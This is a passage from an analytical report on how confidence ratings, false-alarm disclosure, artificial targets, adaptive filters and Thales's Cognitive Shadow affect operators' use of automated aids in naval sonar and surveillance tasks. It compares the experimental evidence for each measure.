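They did pay attention to the labels. When the software was only somewhat confident, they accepted right advice less often and rejected wrong advice more often. They also took longer and reported a higher workload. They changed how readily they agreed with the software, but were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

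A calculation with invented acceptance rates shows how little such labels can add. Suppose a person without labels accepts 85 per cent of right advice and rejects 70 per cent of wrong advice. If 75 of 100 recommendations are right, the person makes 81.3 correct decisions. The table shows what happens if the person trusts advice with one label somewhat more and advice with the other less.

| Label | Right / wrong advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
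|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 / 5 | 90% | 61% | 43.6 |
| Somewhat confident | 30 / 20 | 78% | 78% | 39.0 |

The total is 82.6, a gain of about one decision in 100, which an experiment could easily miss. The gain is small because even the less confident advice is right more than half the time.

Confidence ratings should help more when low-confidence advice is usually wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. The aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, and pilots who saw the ratings were less likely to follow wrong advice. But many rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

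In the second collision-avoidance experiment, half of the 56 students received a numerical confidence rating, but it showed no benefit. Students with ratings followed 76 per cent of correct advice to turn, compared with 75 per cent for those without. They also followed more of the wrong advice (61 per cent compared with 51 per cent), although this difference was not statistically significant.

The confidence ratings may have been partly responsible. On the hardest problems, the aid displayed a confidence of 65 to 69 per cent and was right about 59 per cent of the time. On the easiest, it displayed 75 to 80 per cent but was always right. A student could reasonably have concluded that the easy and hard problems differed little. The talking periscope aid helped far more because its rising voice marked every mistake.

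### Telling operators the false alarm rate

A navy could instead tell operators how often the system raises false alarms in general. Knocton and colleagues tested this with 70 people from a Canadian university community, who searched sonar images for artificial mines. An automated aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers varied the aid's threshold but kept its overall quality the same, at a d′ of 2.0.

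| Aid's setting | Mines marked | Images without mines wrongly marked | Share of marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 78% | 12% | 87% |
| More false alarms | 90% | 24% | 79% |

Half the participants learned the aid's false alarm rate before each set of images. They trusted the aid more than the others did and were about equally willing to report a mine at both of its threshold settings. Uninformed participants partly copied the aid, reporting mines more readily when it raised more false alarms. Avoiding this is useful because changing the aid's threshold does not make mines more common.

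But disclosure did not significantly improve detection. Across both groups, people answered correctly for 81 to 82 per cent of images with the aid and 84 per cent in a later set without it. When they used the aid that raised more false alarms, they were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects than in the later set. The aid alone would have been right about 83 per cent of the time, so combining it with a person brought no gain. Practice makes the comparison between aided and later unaided performance less certain, since accuracy in the first unaided set was only 70 per cent.

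Participants also learned the wrong number for a real search, where operators need to know the aid's precision, the share of its marks that are correct. Half of the images in the experiment contained a mine, so most marks were correct at either false alarm rate. If only one image in 1,000 contained a mine, about one mark in 155 would be correct at the lower false alarm rate and one in 267 at the higher rate. Knocton and colleagues suggest testing how operators respond when they learn the precision instead.

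### Inserting artificial targets

A much older way to counter the vigilance decrement on sonar watches is to add artificial targets to the display and give operators feedback on their performance. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) tested this in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*. People detected targets much faster in all four initial experiments, and the benefit generally grew as the watch went on. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefit with trained sonar operators and prototype displays of an advanced sonar system.

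Operators became more willing to report targets, which explains a modest rise in false alarms. They also detected targets more efficiently and spent more time looking at the search display, so the gain did not come only from this willingness. Most of the false alarms did little harm because operators quickly recognised and corrected them. Mackie and colleagues also showed that the higher number of targets did not explain the whole benefit.

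Combining feedback with artificial targets is probably wise, since feedback alone can make people more reluctant to report rare targets, and artificial targets make targets more common. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a laboratory test in which the benefit of feedback between blocks of a task depended on people's cognitive ability. One character in six was a target in that task, so the result is a poor guide to a watch on which real targets may be weeks apart.

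With this method, an operator might dismiss a real submarine as another test, or a commander might act on an artificial one before learning what it was. A navy could also insert some targets that the AI does not cue, to measure whether operators still search the rest of the display, but Mackie and colleagues did not test this use.

### Fading out less important contacts

An adaptive display changes what it shows according to the situation or the operator's workload. Hallenberg and Palmgren designed one with the radar division of the Swedish defence company Saab (*Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, 2025). Its filter enlarged the contacts that an AI would rate as important and faded the rest without removing them.

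Six Saab employees tested it, five of whom had operational experience. On a map with 150 contacts, black rings appeared around five contacts every ten seconds, and participants had to click on them. The filter highlighted only three of the five, to imitate software that misses some important contacts. In some rounds, to raise the workload, participants also had to listen to letters and report when one matched the previous letter or, in the hardest version, the letter before that.

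In the hardest version, four people found more ringed contacts with the filter, one found fewer and one found the same number. If the filter made no difference, a split of at least four to one in its favour would still occur by chance about 19 per cent of the time. Under the heaviest workload, people also tended to feel more in control with the filter. Without the letters, four of the six did better with the filter, but none felt more in control with it.

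Which contacts people missed matters more than these totals. With the filter and the letter task, participants found every highlighted contact, but they had more trouble finding the faded ones than they had finding ringed contacts on the ordinary map. Suppose an operator finds 70 per cent of important contacts without a filter, and all of the highlighted ones but only 40 per cent of the faded ones with it. The filter then helps only if it highlights more than half of the important contacts.

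No real AI chose the contacts, and the researchers asked participants to assume the choices were correct. They inferred situational awareness from the number of contacts participants found, not from direct questions. In earlier interviews, operators wanted to know the reasons for the AI's priorities and to be able to override it. They could follow one display window changing by itself, but found two at once confusing and three incomprehensible.

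### A system that predicts its own mistakes

Schulze and colleagues plan to add Cognitive Shadow, software from the defence company Thales, to the surveillance task in which they measured unaided performance. Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada’s sovereignty together* (2026) reports that Canada's defence research agency is considering the software. Daniel Lafond, a Thales scientist and one of Schulze's co-authors, calls it "a security net for human decision making" there.

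Cognitive Shadow trains a machine learning model on contacts that an expert has classified. The model learns how the expert's labels relate to the features of each contact, then predicts how the expert would label a new one. The system can show this prediction as advice from the start, or warn operators when their decision differs from it.

A second model, called a *meta-model*, learns from past cases in which situations the first model tends to be right or wrong. It then gives each new prediction a reliability score between 0 and 1. For example, if the first model had been right for 97 per cent of ships broadcasting on AIS but only 60 per cent of silent ships near ice, the meta-model could learn to score these cases at about 0.97 and 0.60.

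A model of an expert can be more consistent than the expert, who may forget a feature or get tired. But the model also reproduces any habit that the expert applies consistently. The participants in the baseline experiment, whose decisions are meant to help train Cognitive Shadow, often gave suspects a less threatening label. A model could average out many of these errors if they were random slips, but if they came from a cautious strategy, it would learn that strategy and its advice would reinforce the habit in others.

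Similarly, the meta-model can recognise only the kinds of mistake that appear in its data, so it might give a high score to a wrong answer about a tactic that no enemy has used before. At sea, it could also learn from a mistake only once the truth about the ship was known.

Schulze and colleagues also describe using the score to set how much autonomy the AI has. Above a set threshold, the AI would make the decision by itself, and below it the AI would have less autonomy. This could save a great deal of work, but if the AI decided 9,000 contacts a day with an average reliability of 99 per cent, it would get about 90 wrong, and no operator would have checked them.

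In the next phase of the research, Cognitive Shadow will recommend a label for each contact, and in the phase after that it will also show its confidence. No results from either phase seem to be public yet. The earlier experiments suggest that showing confidence will add little unless the low-confidence advice is mostly wrong.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Benefit found | Cost | Trained operators tested? |
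|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | More right advice accepted, but usually no more wrong advice rejected | Usually none, sometimes slower decisions | A few, mostly in other fields |
| Confidence ratings | None overall in two student experiments; some for pilots | More time and effort when confidence is low | Pilots, but no naval operators |
| Disclosing the false alarm rate | More trust and a steadier threshold, but no better detection | No effect on response time | No |
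| Artificial targets with feedback | Much faster detection | Modestly more false alarms | Yes, sonar operators |
| Adaptive filter | Possibly more contacts found under heavy workload | Faded contacts harder to find | Five people with operational experience |
| Cognitive Shadow | Not yet known | Not yet known | No published test in this task |

The case for use on sonar watches is strongest for artificial targets, because their benefit appeared in five experiments and held for trained operators. The main doubt is whether a 1994 result applies to operators who now check an AI's cues while also searching themselves. Explanations have been tested in more experiments and seldom add to workload, so they are worth including, but a navy should not rely on them to protect against wrong advice. Filters need more caution because they can hide contacts that the software has misjudged.
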